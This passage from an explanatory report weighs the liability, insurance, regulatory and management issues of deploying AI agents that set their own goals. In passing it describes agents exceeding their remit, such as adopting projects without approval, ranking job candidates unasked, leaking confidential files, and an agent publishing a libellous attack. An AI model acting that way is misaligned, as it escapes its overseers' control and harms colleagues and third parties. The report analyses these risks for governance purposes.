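The United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) takes this approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country adopts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The wording suits an agent with an assigned job, but a company whose self-directed agent bought furniture could argue that it used the agent only for counting paper clips. A court might well reply that the company used the agent for whatever the agent was free to do.

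Two older cases suggest how courts would approach the question. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer had known when writing the software. It could do so because the program did exactly what the programmer had specified. This approach would be harder to apply to a self-directed agent, because nobody specifies in advance what it will try to buy.

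California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still dispute that their system caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it. Foreseeability will probably be the main dispute in cases about self-directed agents. The company can argue that nobody could have predicted the particular act, and the injured person can reply that anyone who lets an agent choose its own goals should expect some of those goals to be bad.

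It is less clear whether the company can recover its loss from the agent's developer. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two routes that legal scholars have suggested. A court could treat a badly designed agent as a defective product, or make the developer give up profits earned unjustly at other people's expense. Neither is settled law for autonomous agents. An organisation that deploys one today should therefore expect to compensate the people it harms and not count on recovering the money.

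### What insurers will cover

Many older liability policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Insurers have started to exclude it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from general business liability cover. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes libel. A company whose agent published an attack like MJ Rathbun's might have to pay for its own defence. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for the use or development of AI in general, intended for other policies, including those that protect directors.

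Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that insurers increasingly write their own definitions of generative AI in policy wording and include autonomous agents in them. One presenter warned that this could result in "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role".

Nobody knows how many insurers will use these clauses, including Joe Lam, who helped write the three standard ones. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption. But she told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk, because a policy without AI cover is hard to sell when every customer uses AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that existing cyber or property policies may still pay for some losses, such as those from a failed logistics platform. An insurer that wanted to price the risk would find it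 far easier to assess an agent with one job and a complete log than an agent that is free to take up any task.

### Oversight rules and records

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems largely by their intended purpose. A system is high-risk if its purpose falls in a listed area, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Organisations that use one must assign trained people to oversee it and give them the authority to intervene. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed areas and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

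These rules don't forbid an agent from working overnight, but self-direction is a problem because the agent may change its own purpose. An assistant that schedules job interviews, for example, might begin ranking the candidates without being asked. If an organisation changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the organisation takes on the heavier duties of the system's provider. Whether a change made by the agent itself would count is open to argument, but a regulator is unlikely to accept the agent's role as an excuse.

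Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access before deployment, make particular people accountable, and choose when a person must approve an action. This is easy to apply to an agent that only proposes goals, because a person can approve each proposal. If an agent adopts goals without asking, the organisation would need a list of forbidden subjects as well as forbidden actions, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

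### One agent and many confidences

Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. One team handled this by giving its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. That works when every run begins with a request, because the harness can look up who made it. When the agent starts a run by itself, there is no employee whose access rights the harness can apply.

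The harness then needs some other rule for what a shared agent may read. If the agent may read whatever any of its users can read, it could disclose salaries from personnel files to the sales team, and Audel has a poor record of keeping information confidential. Limiting the agent to what all its users can read would leave it with little more than company-wide material such as the newsletter.

Sellers avoid the problem by offering separate agents instead of one shared agent. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that each member of a company's workspace can create one personal dot. The employer can also set up what OpenAI calls specialist agents, each with its own identity and credentials for one defined job. A dot can still pass on something it shouldn't, but it starts with only one person's confidential information. The drawback is that no agent has information from more than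 one department, as with the subscription renewal that only one manager's dot noticed.

### The restrictions on OpenClaw

OpenClaw was the first persistent agent that many organisations had to decide whether to allow, and some decided against it. WIRED reported in February 2026 that Meta and other technology companies had restricted it over security fears. In March the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing risks such as unauthorised data deletion, data leaks and excessive energy use. At the same time, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it.

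Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own program based on OpenClaw.

The objections were mainly to what the software could access, and they would also apply to an agent that never chose a goal. Many of them have technical fixes, though OpenClaw has been slow to make these the default. The Register's reviewer found that version 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install but still did not turn on its sandbox automatically or encrypt stored passwords. A rival called NanoClaw runs agents in containers by default. An organisation that banned OpenClaw for its security could reasonably allow a better-contained agent without deciding whether agents should set their own goals.

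### Colleagues who never asked for it

Managers usually decide whether to deploy an agent, and other people deal with its output. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and staff without management duties reported at least one bad effect of AI on their work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. The effects included stress, mental fatigue and being overwhelmed by the volume of AI output. The survey covered AI of every kind, but an agent that creates its own projects seems likely to add to that volume.

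It also makes responsibilities unclear. If an agent starts to rewrite the installation guide, the person who maintains the guide may stop work on it, and the agent may drop the project a week later. If two managers give the agent conflicting instructions, someone has to decide which it should follow. Staff may also worry about losing their jobs. In the same survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. The previous year's respondents had expected about twice as many reductions as this year's respondents reported. Even so, people who think an agent is there to replace them have little reason to correct its mistakes.

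Most of the remedies are ordinary management practices. The agent needs a named manager and a public list of its current projects, and colleagues need to be able to turn down its help. Pan and colleagues found that many teams introduce agents to their own employees first, where mistakes do less harm and experts are nearby to catch them. This approach also suits a self-directed agent, provided the employees agree to spend time on it.

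### The case for going ahead

The most common argument for persistent agents is that they can work when people aren't working. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed could let their agents work in the background, and some processed a batch of requests overnight. According to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026), OpenAI's own agents start investigating as soon as somebody reports a bug in the company's Slack. These are real gains, but a timer or a bug report is enough to start the work, so the agents don't need to choose their own goals.

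Competition gives a company good reason to look into agents when large rivals are scaling them, but it is a weaker argument for agents that set their own goals. Most of those rivals are scaling agents with assigned goals, so a company can keep up with them without letting its agents choose their own.

An agent with more initiative may raise a problem nobody thought to ask about, such as an unsent invoice. This justifies letting it look for problems and propose goals, but letting it adopt those goals without asking needs further justification. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of when that justification exists.

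Suppose an agent thinks of ten goals a week, and its manager would approve four. If the agent has to ask, the manager spends a minute on each goal, or ten minutes in all. If it adopts all ten without asking, the manager saves those ten minutes but has to find and undo six unwanted projects, which takes two hours at 20 minutes each. Adopting goals without asking is therefore worthwhile only if starting the four good ones early is worth at least 110 minutes of the manager's time, or 27.5 minutes each. A project finished by morning might be worth that, but the manager could get the same benefit by approving the goals before going home.

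The answer changes if mistakes take almost no time to undo. If undoing each unwanted project takes one minute, adopting all ten takes the manager six minutes instead of ten, even before counting the early start. The one team in Pan and colleagues' study that allowed free exploration was in roughly this position, because automatic checks kept bad changes inside the sandbox.

### What sellers offer instead

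Most commercial products do not let an agent set its own goals. The buyer sets the goal, and the agent chooses how to reach it and sometimes when to work on it.

OpenAI (2026) went furthest in giving companies control with Presence, which it introduced in July for jobs such as customer support. Each deployment starts with one job. The company using it writes the policies and decides when the agent needs approval or must hand over to a person. Codex suggests changes to the agent, and the company's team tests and approves them. OpenAI reports that Presence resolves 75% of the calls to its own English-language support line without human help. But OpenAI is reporting on a product it sells, and of the outside companies it names, BBVA and IAG were still "exploring" uses and SoftBank was testing.

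Dots have more room, because they can also suggest work that nobody assigned.

| Product | Who sets the goals | What the agent chooses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The company, one job per deployment | How to handle each request | Approved actions, with handover to a person |
| Specialist dot | The employer, one job per agent | How to do the job | Credentials for that job only |
| Personal dot | The user | Methods, timing and what to suggest | Read-only access while it looks for work |
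| Codex persistent mode | The user, then the agent adds follow-up tasks | Methods, timing and further tasks | Approval for changes outside the user's system |
| Headlong | The agent | Nearly everything | Whatever the operator has put around it |

A company looking to buy an agent that sets its own goals has few options. OpenAI offered Presence and the specialist dots only through limited programmes or pilots when it announced them. The persistent mode had not been released by early September, and Laude describes Headlong as research software.

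It is hard to tell from this whether anyone wants an agent that sets its own goals and runs indefinitely. Sellers may have found no demand, or they may be holding such products back because they would share the blame for accidents. Usage figures won't soon show which, because dots are on by default for Enterprise customers and many companies will have them without having chosen them. More useful measures are how many users let a dot act on its own suggestions without approval, and how many of those users go back to requiring approval after a month.

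Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that most organisations deliberately chose the narrower arrangement, giving up capability to keep control. Pan and colleagues think it could last as a design principle even when agents improve. Demand for more autonomy is most likely in software and research, where tests can catch bad work easily and an unexpected project may be worth having. An accounts department seems to have little reason to want one.

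### Gartner's forecast, eighteen months on

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also complained of "agent washing", in which sellers relabel chatbots and older automation as agents.

The forecast still has about a year to run. The growth in McKinsey's survey is consistent with it, because a company that starts ten projects, cancels four and scales six would support both Gartner's prediction and McKinsey's figure. It is also unclear what counts as a cancellation. OpenAI discontinued Pulse, but parts of it survive as scheduled tasks, and a project that shrinks from a self-directed agent to a nightly report could count as a failure or a success.

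Gartner's reasons have held up so far, but it is too early to judge its percentage. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents say costs have limited their use of AI, the share reporting any effect on profit hasn't changed, and insurers are writing exclusions into their policies. All three problems are worse for agents that choose their own work, so projects using them would probably be among the first cancelled. A high cancellation rate need not be bad news, because a company can afford to drop four in ten trials if they are cheap and well contained. It has a bigger problem if it can't tell which trials to drop.
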